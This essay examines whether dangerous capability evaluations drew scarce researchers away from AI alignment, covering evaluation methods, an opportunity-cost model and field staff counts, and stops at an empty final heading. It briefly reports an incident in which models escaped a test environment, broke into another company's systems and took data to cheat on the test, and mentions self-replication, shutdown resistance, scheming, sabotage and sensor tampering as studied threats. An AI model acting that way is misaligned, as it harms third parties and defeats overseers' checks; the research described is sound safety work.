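# The argument that dangerous capability evaluations drew scarce researchers away from AI alignment

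## Capability evaluations, alignment research and opportunity cost

A dangerous capability evaluation (evaluation for short) is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as aid a weapons project, attack computer networks or act autonomously for long periods. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. From about 2022, many people who worry about the risks of advanced AI took jobs in evaluation. Some members of the AI safety community think this growth was not worth the alignment research that the same people could have done. Whether they are right depends on how many people moved into evaluation, what those people would otherwise have done, and how valuable each kind of work is.

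### How an evaluation works

Researchers begin an evaluation with a scenario in which an AI causes harm. One of the earliest scenarios involved "autonomous replication", which ARC Evals (later the nonprofit METR) defined as an AI's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The team worried that if a system with harmful goals could also copy itself and resist shutdown, nobody could put an upper limit on the damage.

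Evaluators have to turn a scenario into tasks they can run on a computer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, described the procedure to Daniel Filan in 2024 in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Evaluators ask what activities the scenario would involve, such as finding someone who will rent out servers while the authorities try to prevent it. Then they look for a similar task that they can code and repeat. The test becomes less realistic at each step. The most realistic version might take weeks and use tens of thousands of dollars of computing, so evaluators also write shorter, cheaper tasks, and they can't let a model commit crimes. In one of ARC Evals' simpler tasks, the model had to install the best available open-source language model on a server.

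During the test, a program repeatedly prompts the model for its next action. The model can run code on a remote machine, see the results, control a browser and write out its reasoning. If an action is safe and legal, the researchers carry it out and return the output. Otherwise they simulate the result. For example, when the model sends an email, they intercept it and one of them replies as the recipient, following the experiment's instructions.

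A model can fail such a task for uninteresting reasons, such as a prompt in the wrong format. Evaluators therefore spend much of their time on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. But the score may then partly reflect the testers' own cleverness. Barnes's remedy is to remove avoidable failures on one set of tasks and then score the model on another. In Filan's example, testers with fifty tasks might tune their methods on ten and count only the other forty. Practice has been rougher. When Barnes's team tested GPT-4 before its release, OpenAI had not given them access to fine-tune it (to train it further on chosen examples), so they patched some weaknesses by hand. A person following fixed rules stood in for a web-browsing tool, because the team expected somebody to build a good one soon. Elicitation remains unsettled.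 The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

The simplest score is the share of tasks that the model completes. Barnes would prefer a scale on which each step represents the same increase in danger, so that researchers could plot successive models and see how close they are getting to a threshold. An ordinary benchmark is usually just a data set and a score, whereas an evaluation also has a threshold that should trigger a decision when a model crosses it. ARC Evals suggested that developers of a model past the replication threshold might have to protect it against theft, monitor it closely and show that it behaves as intended. A 2022 job advertisement for the same team, *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a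 researcher and a webdev*, stated a stricter rule, that a laboratory that reaches capability threshold X should not train a larger model until it reaches alignment threshold Y. This rule bears on the dispute over staff because reaching Y requires research that evaluators who only measure X don't do.

A result below the threshold serves as a safety argument, because a model that lacks a dangerous capability is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by using it. ARC Evals found that the public models at the time failed at fairly basic steps, but warned that it had not yet fine-tuned them. Such findings go out of date quickly. METR used to list discovering new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI systems would probably do at some point, and its page now has a footnote saying that they can do it.

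Some evaluations measure how well people perform a task with a model's help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites two such studies on biological risk. In one, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with nonexperts who had only the internet. In the other, a trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, access to AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage laboratory work. The first study alone would suggest a much more alarming level of risk than the second alone, so the choice of task deserves as much attention as the score.

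Capability evaluations take a lot of labour of quite different kinds. Barnes told Filan that tasks become harder to build as they demand rarer expertise, and that top machine-learning research engineers, whom her team needed for some of its tests, are in short supply. She also described much of the work as drudgery, such as organising contractors and checking data sets for silly errors. So only part of an evaluation team's hours comes from people an alignment group would compete to hire.

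### Three kinds of alignment research

The work that evaluation may have deprived of people falls roughly into training methods, interpretability and theory.

A training method is a way of trying to produce a model that behaves as intended. *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?*, an online explainer, describes one example, iterated distillation and amplification, as using relatively weak AI systems that humans can check to train slightly stronger ones. In a typical version, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving these to copies of a weak model. The developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new model. The developers hope that each model will inherit the good behaviour of the previous one, but it could also inherit errors.

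Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Apollo Research, a London organisation, has published a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It is designed to split a trained network's parameters, the numbers that make it up, into simple components that add up to the original network, with only a few mattering for any given input. If this worked on a large model, researchers could study its mechanisms one at a time.

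Alignment theory is conceptual and mathematical work meant to hold for systems stronger than today's. It includes agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is for a system to have goals and act on them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of how to get an AI system to report what it knows. This is hard partly because the system may not use human concepts. It might represent a room as an arrangement of atoms, while the person asking wants to know whether there is a chair in it. Theorists look for a training procedure that would make the system translate honestly between its concepts and human ones, even where no human can check the answer.

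### Measuring what a model can do and changing what it tends to do

An evaluation produces information about a model without changing it, so any benefit depends on what people do with that information. A training method is meant to change the model's tendencies directly. Most of the argument about diverted researchers rests on this difference.

A model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as CSIS points out, if it obediently helps a criminal. A model that breaks rules in an attempt to be helpful may be misaligned without being dangerous. Some incidents require both dangerous capability and misbehaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed one in which models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment, broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test.

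The contrast does not always hold in practice. Interpretability research is also mostly measurement, though of a model's internals, and people in the field count it as alignment research. Tests for deception are harder to classify. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues (2023) divided their new organisation's agenda between interpretability and behavioural tests for models that appear aligned but aren't. The behavioural tests were to cover both deception as a whole and the separate skills it requires, so a study of alignment would include a capability evaluation. In July 2026 Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that the model's operators did not intend.

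Barnes described another hybrid to Filan, in which researchers deliberately build a deceptive model, put it through a developer's normal training and see whether the deception survives. The result measures how well an alignment method works. She also thinks many tests of alignment require good capability measurement. For example, testers who see a model behave well need to know whether it understands enough about its own training to fake the behaviour.

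Strictly defined, dangerous capability evaluations do not include tests of a model's tendencies, but organisations that call themselves evaluators do both, and the mix has changed over time. In its 2022 advertisement, ARC promised alignment evaluations for later. METR now says its research has historically been about capabilities, and more recently also about whether AI agents take actions that no human intended and whether people could detect and contain them. A count that treats all of METR's staff as lost to alignment research therefore includes some people who study misaligned behaviour.

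### Opportunity cost, marginal value and fungibility

The complaint about evaluations uses terms from economics. Suppose four bakers together make 400 loaves a day, and the owner moves one of them to the till. The opportunity cost of the move is the value of the best alternative use of that baker's time, which here is baking. The oven was nearly full with three people working, so the remaining three still make 380 loaves. The opportunity cost is therefore 20 loaves, rather than the average of 100 per baker. Those 20 loaves are the fourth baker's marginal contribution, the difference that one person more or less makes to the total.

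Marginal value can also exceed the average. If the baker who moved was the only one who could repair the oven, the bakery might lose far more than 100 loaves the next time the oven broke down. In research, marginal value is the contribution of the marginal researcher, the next person to join or leave a field. The average achievement of those already in the field is a poor guide to that contribution.

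Fungibility is how readily people or money used for one kind of work could be used for another. A baker working at the till can go back to baking, but a cashier who has never baked can't. Hiring that cashier can reduce the amount of bread the bakery makes only indirectly, because the owner could have spent the wage on flour or on another baker, if one was available. Money is usually more fungible than people, but it can't buy skills that nobody on the market has.

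Dangerous capability evaluations are also useful, and may be worth some loss of alignment research. Any use of researchers' time has an opportunity cost, so critics need to show that the alignment research given up was worth more than the evaluations gained.

### How evaluation became an employer

In 2022 the evaluations project was a new team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), run by Barnes, who reported to ARC's head, Paul Christiano. According to *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev*, the team worked largely apart from ARC's other projects and took fellows from SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. Evaluation therefore recruited from at least one source of alignment researchers from the start. According to METR's list of announcements, the team announced its plan to leave ARC on 19 September 2023 and took the name METR, short for Model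 Evaluation and Threat Research, on 4 December 2023. By August 2026 METR was reporting around $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months.

Apollo Research announced itself on 30 May 2023, with some starter funding and a plan to audit leading AI companies' models from outside. In January 2026 it said it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission (Apollo Research, 2026). One reason it gave was that market demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it doubted a nonprofit could meet that demand at scale.

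Governments became involved in the same period. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* dates the institute's launch to 2 November 2023 and describes it as the permanent form of the existing Frontier AI Taskforce. The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), put evaluation first among three core functions, ahead of foundational safety research and the exchange of information. The paper said that evaluations alone could not ensure safe development. The tests it listed also covered "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control, so the institute's remit was never limited to capabilities. A note in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* records that the institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

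The United States placed its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency, and the two institutes jointly tested at least one model before its release. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced plans to turn the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

AI companies were evaluating models before either government was. In November 2023, the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top AI companies, where outsiders could not verify the results. The companies' own safety policies have since added to this work. In February 2025, METR listed safety policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Many developers' policies follow an idea METR helped prototype, in which planned safeguards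 increase with measured capability, so these companies need people to measure it.

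## The argument stated premise by premise

No single text seems to contain the whole argument. People have made parts of it in forum posts and comments, and some who accept one part reject another. Reconstructed from those parts, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Evaluation took on many people with machine-learning skill and concern about AI risk.
2. Such people were scarce.
3. Many of them would otherwise have done alignment research.
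4. Their alignment research would have been worth more than their evaluation work.

Conclusion: the growth of evaluation had a net cost.

The last step does not follow from the four premises alone, which establish only that some evaluators would have done more good elsewhere. Suppose 25 of 100 evaluators would otherwise have done more valuable work in alignment research, and the other 75 would have written advertising software. All four premises could be true, and the world could still have gained from evaluation's growth, because 75 people now work on AI risk who otherwise wouldn't.

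### Who holds which part

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, calls evaluations "a go-to project for people who want to prevent extinction risks". Another member of the community has said online that no other decision did as much to determine where AI safety's talent went. Both are insiders' impressions, and neither is backed by a count of researchers. Some kinds of evaluation also need more people than others. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes contrasted cheap automated benchmarks with tests in which many researchers probe a model for months, and said that her team did the labour-intensive kind.

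The clearest early statement of scarcity is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, from March 2023. He estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people researching machine-learning capabilities, and that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people. Those figures show that few people were doing alignment research, but the argument requires that few were able to do it, which the figures don't show. If able candidates were plentiful, an alignment group that lost a researcher to METR would hire another and lose little.

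Nguyen and Barnett's *PSA*, from June 2026, names only a few groups that work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, including ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. They write that much of the rest of the community does indirect work, and capability evaluations are their first example. But they say they aren't necessarily calling this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. One reply put the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred. That figure also included people researching interpretability, how to supervise stronger models, and how to provoke misbehaviour in existing systems, so the disagreement is largely about what counts as alignment research.

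None of these authors directly asserts that many evaluators would otherwise have done alignment research, but there are individual cases, such as Geoffrey Irving. He led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, including DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, before he joined UK AISI. In an essay the institute published, he explained that he still thought direct technical safety work was critically important, but that coordination was "important and under-resourced". He later announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit for alignment research. Irving could clearly do alignment research, so he fits the claim about diversion. But his explanation for joining suggests that he thought his government work was worth at least as much as what he gave up, which would mean he rejected the fourth premise.

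John Wentworth and the ControlAI adviser each support half of the fourth premise. Wentworth, an independent-minded critic of the field, thinks the hardest alignment problems are badly neglected. The adviser thinks evaluations are worth little or do harm, but would send evaluators into advocacy, not alignment research. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, was more selective. He doubted, for example, the value of testing whether AI can automate machine-learning research, because he thought the results would worry only people who already believed in existential risk from AI. A commenter disagreed, saying that many people dismiss the risk as science fiction and might stop doing so once AI was doing that research. None of them compares a year of an evaluator's work with a year of the same person's alignment research, as the argument requires.

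### The accounting

Let N be the number of people who work in evaluation. A share p of them, the diversion share, would otherwise have done alignment research, and the remaining 1 − p would have had other jobs. Let e be the value of a year of one evaluator's work, including any help it gives to alignment research. Let a be the value of a year of alignment research by one of the diverted people, and o the value of a year of work in one of the other jobs. These three values need a common unit, such as a fixed reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe.

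The field then yields N·e a year, and the work it displaces would have been worth N·[p·a + (1 − p)·o]. The growth of evaluation was a net loss only if

p·a + (1 − p)·o > e.

If the value per person stays the same as the field grows, the field's size, N, determines how large the gain or loss is, but not whether it is a gain or a loss.

A different condition applies to current evaluators who could switch to alignment research. Each one who switches gives up e and adds a, so the switch is worthwhile if a > e. Neither p nor o matters, because the comparison doesn't involve what the other evaluators would have done.

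Suppose, purely for illustration, that N = 100, p = 0.25, e = 1, a = 2 and o = 0. The field produces 100 units. Without it, 25 of these people would each have produced 2 units of alignment research, and the other 75 would have produced nothing of value to AI safety. The field's net gain is therefore 50 units. Moving the 25 to alignment research would still be an improvement of 25, because it would add 50 units of alignment research and lose 25 of evaluation. So a critic could be right that these 25 people should be working on alignment, but wrong that evaluation as a whole was a mistake. With these values of p, e and o, the whole field is a net loss only if a exceeds 4.

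That threshold depends heavily on p and somewhat less on what the other evaluators would have done. With e fixed at 1, the field is a net loss when a exceeds the following values.

| Diversion share p | Threshold for a if o = 0 | Threshold for a if o = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.17 |

Setting o to zero favors evaluation, because some of those 75 people might have gone into AI policy or computer security, where they would also have reduced the risk. If their other jobs would have been as valuable as evaluation (o = e), the threshold falls to a = e whatever p is, and the field is a net loss exactly when switching from alignment to evaluation is. In the original example, where a is only 2, the field becomes a net loss once o passes two-thirds, and most of the lost value then comes from work outside alignment.

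The value of e is the difference an evaluator makes compared with what would have happened anyway. *What's the deal with evals*, a short sceptical post, warns nonprofits against paying for tests that AI companies would have built themselves. For such a test, e is close to zero, however good the test is. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluations with no effect on deployment make later ones less influential, so e may also fall over time.

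The calculation so far assumes that every evaluator contributes equally, which is surely false. Ngo expects the quality of evaluations to be heavy-tailed, as in most of science, so that a few pieces of work account for much of the value. Suppose the best 20 of the 100 evaluators produce 80 of the 100 units, and the other 80 people produce 0.25 each. If the 25 who could do alignment research all come from the weaker 80, moving them loses about 6 units and adds 50. If they include the best 20, moving them loses about 81 units and adds the same 50. The second case deserves some weight because alignment groups look for skills, such as research engineering, that Barnes has also had trouble finding.

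The definition of alignment research also affects p and a in opposite directions. A broad definition that includes interpretability and the training of current models makes it more plausible that a quarter of evaluators would have done some, but a then has to be an average over a great deal of ordinary work. A narrow definition, restricted to the hardest problems of aligning superintelligence, may justify a much higher a for anyone who makes headway, but it excludes most evaluators. If only 2 in 100 could have made such headway, p is 0.02, and with o at zero their work would have to be worth more than 50 times an evaluator's before the whole field was a loss. Critics have to use the same definition for both quantities, because taking p from the broad one and a from the narrow one would make the loss look far greater than either supports.

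Finally, a rule for switching that works for one person can fail when a whole group follows it. Suppose the first evaluator to leave would add 2 units of alignment research and the last of the 25 almost nothing, with a steady decline in between, perhaps because the best projects and supervisors were soon taken. All 25 together would add about 25 units, only enough to replace the evaluation work they gave up. It would be best to move about half of them, but each of the 25, judging before anyone had left, would see a gain from going.

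*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, compares this kind of reasoning to an investor's plan to buy into a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. Both depend on what other people do, and both make it easy to fool oneself. The author advises choosing as if deciding for many others as well. An evaluator who followed this advice would ask what would happen if everyone in a similar position left. They might still leave, but they would need a better reason than the average value of alignment research.

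### Crowding out advocacy and speeding up AI

People often combine the argument about diverted researchers with other complaints about evaluation. These need different evidence and lead to different advice.

One complaint is that evaluation takes effort away from campaigning for regulation. The ControlAI adviser argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that evaluations make sense only where the law forbids companies to deploy dangerous systems, and that they "crowd out effort at passing such regulations". The adviser recommends that evaluators consider informing lawmakers and the public about extinction risk. In the accounting, advocacy belongs under o. If this complaint is right, evaluation could be a net loss even if no evaluator would have done alignment research. The complaint also doesn't depend on machine-learning skill being scarce, since explaining a risk to a legislator takes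 other abilities. Commenters on the essay replied that lawmakers find it easier to pass a rule when people already know how to enforce it, so evaluators may be making regulation more likely.

Another complaint is that evaluations speed up AI development. *What's the deal with evals* says they have "steep capabilities externalities", meaning side effects that make AI more capable. The suggested mechanism is competition. Each new test gives companies another measure on which their models don't yet score well, and engineers work to raise the score. The post doesn't measure this effect, and its author invites readers to disagree. If the effect were large enough, e would be negative, and the field would do harm even if it had no opportunity cost because every evaluator had been idle before.

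If critics subtract such side effects from e, they must also subtract them from a. *What just happened?* makes the same accusation against alignment research, with a detailed history. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on applying this method to language models, partly as a step towards supervising stronger systems. The essay also describes WebGPT, an OpenAI project to let a model look things up on the internet. Several researchers joined it because they thought a model with access to sources would be more honest. According to the essay, WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

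Paul Christiano, who worked on the feedback methods at OpenAI, has argued that they weren't very important to ChatGPT's effect. The essay disputes this, citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred a small model trained with feedback to one more than a hundred times larger trained without it. That finding shows that the method made a better product, but not how much later ChatGPT would have appeared if alignment researchers hadn't worked on it. Still, the finding is enough that critics of evaluation have to defend a positive value for *a*.

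### Wentworth's streetlight

The complaint most similar to the diversion argument is that researchers drift towards problems on which they can make progress. Its best-known statement is Wentworth's postmortem of the field, *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024. The central image comes from an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks that most AI safety researchers similarly pick easy problems over those that might decide whether humanity survives. He says he won't argue for that claim in the post and links to other writing for it, but he does explain how he thinks it happened.

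His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers with similar training. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge for a few months, understands why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Neither Bob nor his funders can easily measure whether his work makes survival more likely, but they can all see his results. Over time, the field fills with researchers like Bob.

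Wentworth thinks something similar happens inside AI companies. The head of a company racing to build advanced AI needs a safety strategy, and can choose between a thinker whose views rule out racing and one whose views might permit it. The company adopts the second thinker's view, or an even more permissive version of it.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers also avoid the hard problems of their own accord. His example is Carol, who notices that an AI system able to tamper with its sensors could hide its failures completely. Researchers could then no longer test a method, see it fail and improve it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies this, for instance by saying that the easier version is useful progress, or that it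 will help to align near-term AIs which can then solve the rest. Wentworth calls this "flinching away", and thinks it pointless to refute the justification, because Carol will find another.

He proposes recruiting different people. He blames the field's reliance on effective altruism clubs at universities, which supply fairly typical science and engineering students. He says that starting to make progress on the core problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not necessarily the degree. He would also keep these recruits largely separate from the existing field, so that they reward one another for progress on the hard problems.

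The characters are invented, and Wentworth provides no data on real careers. He also acknowledges that selection would favour easy work even if that work were also the right work to do. So the model may explain why a kind of research is popular, but it isn't evidence of how valuable that research is.

Others explain the growth of evaluation in similar ways. A commenter replying to *What's the deal with evals* suggested that funders like evaluations because the work gives them something concrete to point to, whereas theoretical research may well produce nothing tangible. Ngo thinks evaluation is unusually easy to get started in, and worries that this hides how hard it is to do well.

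But Wentworth's views also weaken the argument about diverted researchers. Bob is already doing alignment research, and an evaluator who left to work alongside him would, by Wentworth's standards, still be working on a tractable problem instead of a core one. Wentworth also thinks that the typical recruit can't make progress on the core problems, which would make p very small for the work he values most. Alice did leave a hard alignment problem, but only after finding that she had nothing to contribute to it. If many evaluators have a history like hers, evaluation disproportionately drew away the people whose alignment research would have been worth least.

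### The same argument against interpretability

The argument works just as well with "interpretability" in place of "evaluation" and "alignment theory" in place of "alignment research". Interpretability attracted many skilled people who worry about AI risk. Some of them could have done theory, and theory may be worth more.

Critics have made much the same complaint about interpretability. *A rocket interpretability analogy* compares interpretability researchers to the scientists of the American moon programme, who could think of their rockets as a great scientific endeavour even though similar technology could deliver a warhead to a Soviet city. It suggests that interpretability dominates alignment research partly because AI companies can use it to improve their models, and that it gets far more effort than its promise justifies. A commenter on Wentworth's postmortem recalled complaining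 that too many junior researchers did interpretability instead of other technical work.

One reply to the rocket comparison gives a less sinister explanation for interpretability's popularity. Its author thinks researchers like the field because they can define a project, make progress and quickly learn whether an idea works. Most research that could help align much stronger systems offers none of this. The author calls such research "utterly soul grinding to work on", but accepts that one could reasonably want more people to attempt it anyway. The author also thinks commercial incentives account for little of interpretability's popularity, and that its failure so far to improve capabilities may even have counted against it.

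This is a problem for critics who count interpretability among the work that evaluation displaced. If interpretability is itself a poor use of researchers, little or nothing is lost when a researcher does evaluation instead. To count those researchers as a loss, the critics have to explain why interpretability is worth more than evaluation. They can't just point out that evaluation is popular and tractable, because interpretability is too.

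One effective altruist (EA) has complained that other fields concerned with humanity's long-term future were progressing slowly because the best people kept going into AI alignment. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* encourages EAs to try technical safety research, but its author later added a note toning down the post's claims about policy careers. In the note, the author accepts that AI policy research is also extremely neglected, and that some people could have spent the time they put into deep technical knowledge learning about policy instead.

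The argument depends on the premise that the researchers' alternative work was worth more. Its other premises, that the field hired many people, that they were scarce and that they had alternatives, are true of almost any popular activity in a small community. On their own, those premises would also condemn the expansion of alignment research that the critics want. The premise about value avoids this problem because it can be true of evaluation and false of interpretability, or the reverse. But the other premises don't support it, so it needs separate evidence.

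A critic who accepts this should be able to say roughly how many evaluators there should be. In the example where the value of extra alignment researchers falls steadily from 2 to 0, the case for moving people ends after about a dozen evaluators have left and about 88 remain. Someone who would make the same complaint about those 88, and again after another dozen had left, probably objects to evaluation for a different reason, such as its effect on regulation or on the pace of AI development.

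## The number of people who do evaluation work

The argument's first premise is that evaluation work took on many people who were skilled in machine learning and concerned about AI risk. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the most useful count, in which evaluation organisations employed about 100 of the 604 people working on technical AI safety in September 2025, or one in six. Other reasonable ways of classifying the same people put the share anywhere from about a tenth to a quarter. These figures support the premise that evaluation became a large employer for such a small field, but they don't show that other research shrank. Interpretability grew over the same years, and alignment theory stayed about the same small size.

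### McAleese's table

McAleese listed the organisations he could find that do technical AI safety work and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two half-time workers as one. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's published work, and then made what he called "an intuitive guess". He put each organisation in one category, such as evaluation or interpretability. His estimates add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without the 25 FTEs at three organisations that closed in 2024.

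| Kind of organisation | FTEs in 2025 | Share of total | FTEs at organisations that began in 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 100 | 17% | 100 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% | 65 |
| Alignment theory | 12 | 2% | 1 |
| Everything else | 370 | 61% | 77 |
| Total | 604 | 100% | 243 |

The evaluation row is made up of 50 full-time-equivalent staff at UK AISI, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. The theory row covers ARC, which has four, and three small groups working on agent foundations. "Everything else" includes the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, many university groups, and programmes that train new researchers.

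Critics' best evidence is in the last column. Evaluation accounts for 41% of the staff at organisations that began in 2023 or later, more than any other category. But interpretability accounts for another 27%, mostly at Goodfire and Transluce, so people were joining that field too. The column also excludes people hired since 2023 by older organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

So few people work on alignment theory that losing even a few to evaluation would matter. If one in ten evaluators would otherwise have been a theorist, there would have been 22 theorists instead of 12. The table shows one large loss to theory, which evaluation doesn't seem to have caused. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, had ten FTEs working on agent foundations, and McAleese marks that work as having ended in 2024. His separate table of non-technical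 organisations lists the institute as an advocacy group with five FTEs.

All these numbers are rough. McAleese at first listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. After a commenter noticed, he replaced both rows with one of 30. The correction removed 20 FTEs, which is more than he estimates work at Apollo. Another commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30. McAleese tried to count only teams that work on safety full time, and he accepted that he might be missing many company employees who spend part of their time on it.

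Another commenter pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years had gone up when he revised them, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher than his estimate. If so, and if none of the people he missed work on evaluation, evaluation's share would fall to 8 to 11%. If he missed evaluators in the same proportion as everyone else, the share would still be 17%. He probably did miss some evaluators, because UK AISI's own staff count is twice his.

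### Other ways to label the same people

The table gives each organisation only one category, so it misclassifies some people. It counts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, although Anthropic also tests its models for dangerous capabilities and works on training methods. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are in other categories, which also leave out any evaluators on their staff. In total, the table lists 90 FTEs at these three companies and Meta, and counts none of them as evaluators.

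The evaluation label has the opposite fault, because it covers people who do other work. UK AISI lists alignment, control of misaligned systems and safeguards against misuse among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse and autonomy. In April 2025 it appointed a Head of Testing and a Head of Alignment, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). In February 2026 it also announced funding for 60 alignment projects outside the institute, and the people working on them may appear in other rows of McAleese's table or in none.

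McAleese's label also classifies all of Apollo's staff as evaluators, although its 2023 advertisement, *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, described separate teams for evaluations and interpretability and a small policy team.

Some evaluators are missing from the technical table. McAleese lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with ten FTEs, among the non-technical organisations, and also counts 25 of UK AISI's people there as governance staff. Moving the Center's ten FTEs to the technical table would raise the share only from 17% to 18%, but many smaller bodies don't appear in either table. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar institutes in ten countries besides Britain.

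The next table shows how much these choices matter. The fractions are guesses, since no outsider knows how many of Anthropic's safety staff spend their time on evaluations or how UK AISI divides its researchers between testing and alignment.

| Assumption | Evaluation FTEs | Total FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's labels and numbers | 100 | 604 | 17% |
| Half of UK AISI and half of Apollo do other work | 66 | 604 | 11% |
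| A quarter of the AI companies' safety staff do evaluation | 123 | 604 | 20% |
| UK AISI has 100 technical staff instead of 50 | 150 | 654 | 23% |
| UK AISI has 100, and a quarter of company safety staff do evaluation | 173 | 654 | 26% |
| All of these changes together | 113 | 654 | 17% |

The final row returns to 17% because the errors roughly cancel. This is a reason to keep McAleese's figure as a middle estimate, though the errors would not cancel with different guesses about the fractions. In every row of the table, most people in technical AI safety were doing something other than evaluation.

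### Staff numbers over time

McAleese's table is much more reliable for 2025 than for earlier years. To graph the field's growth, he assumed that every organisation had always had as many staff as it has now. His data therefore give Google DeepMind 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year the company began. He acknowledged the problem when a commenter said that his total for 2015 was too high.

The assumption distorts the history of evaluation. All three evaluation organisations have 2023 as their founding year, so in the reconstructed data evaluation jumps from zero FTEs in 2022 to 100 of 522 (19%) in 2023. Its share then appears to fall to 17% by 2025 as other organisations open, even though the evaluation organisations were hiring. The zero for 2022 is also wrong, because METR's predecessor was already working inside ARC.

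UK AISI's own reports suggest a more gradual rise. Its *Third progress report* mentioned 23 new researchers, and an early description of the institute gave it more than 30 technical staff. By 2026 it was reporting more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. That staff figure may be too high. A New York Times article, published in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the institute at "roughly 100 employees", and if that included policy and operations staff, fewer than 100 would be technical.

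Not all of these people have the background that the premise describes. According to The Indian Express, the institute drew its staff from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and they include people who resemble weapons inspectors and public health researchers more than machine-learning engineers. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the people the institute wanted as "some of the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields". But those fields are not all machine learning, and an intelligence analyst who tests whether models could be used in weapons projects was probably never a candidate for a job in interpretability.

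The other two organisations have also become more varied. In late 2026 METR's staff page listed at least 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, apart from its leadership and policy teams. That is compatible with McAleese's 31, but it isn't precise enough to show how fast METR has grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes hiring researchers from leading PhD programmes, along with operations and policy staff, and moving some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. Those contractors add to METR's headcount but may already have been doing evaluation work.

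According to *About Apollo*, Apollo Research now studies how scheming arises, advises governments, and is building Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Evaluations remain central to its research. *Apollo Update May 2026* explains that Apollo needs them to distinguish patterns of behaviour common to many models from the quirks of one. Apollo was recruiting people in London and San Francisco to do basic research on scheming and to design and run evaluations.

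Vacancies could show where employers expect to grow next, but no one except job board operators seems to have counted them across the field. Single advertisements give only a sense of scale. In the 2023 advertisement *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, Apollo said it hoped to make two to four offers for its evaluations team. At that scale, one experienced alignment researcher choosing Apollo over another group would have made a noticeable difference to both groups.

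The number of evaluators outside METR, Apollo and UK AISI is largely unknown. The Indian Express named Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries with institutes like Britain's, and reported that the American institute would receive only about $10 million in 2026. The worldwide number of evaluators is therefore certainly higher than the total for those three organisations. It is much less certain how many of the additional evaluators come from the AI safety community and so count towards the premise.

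### Falling shares and falling counts

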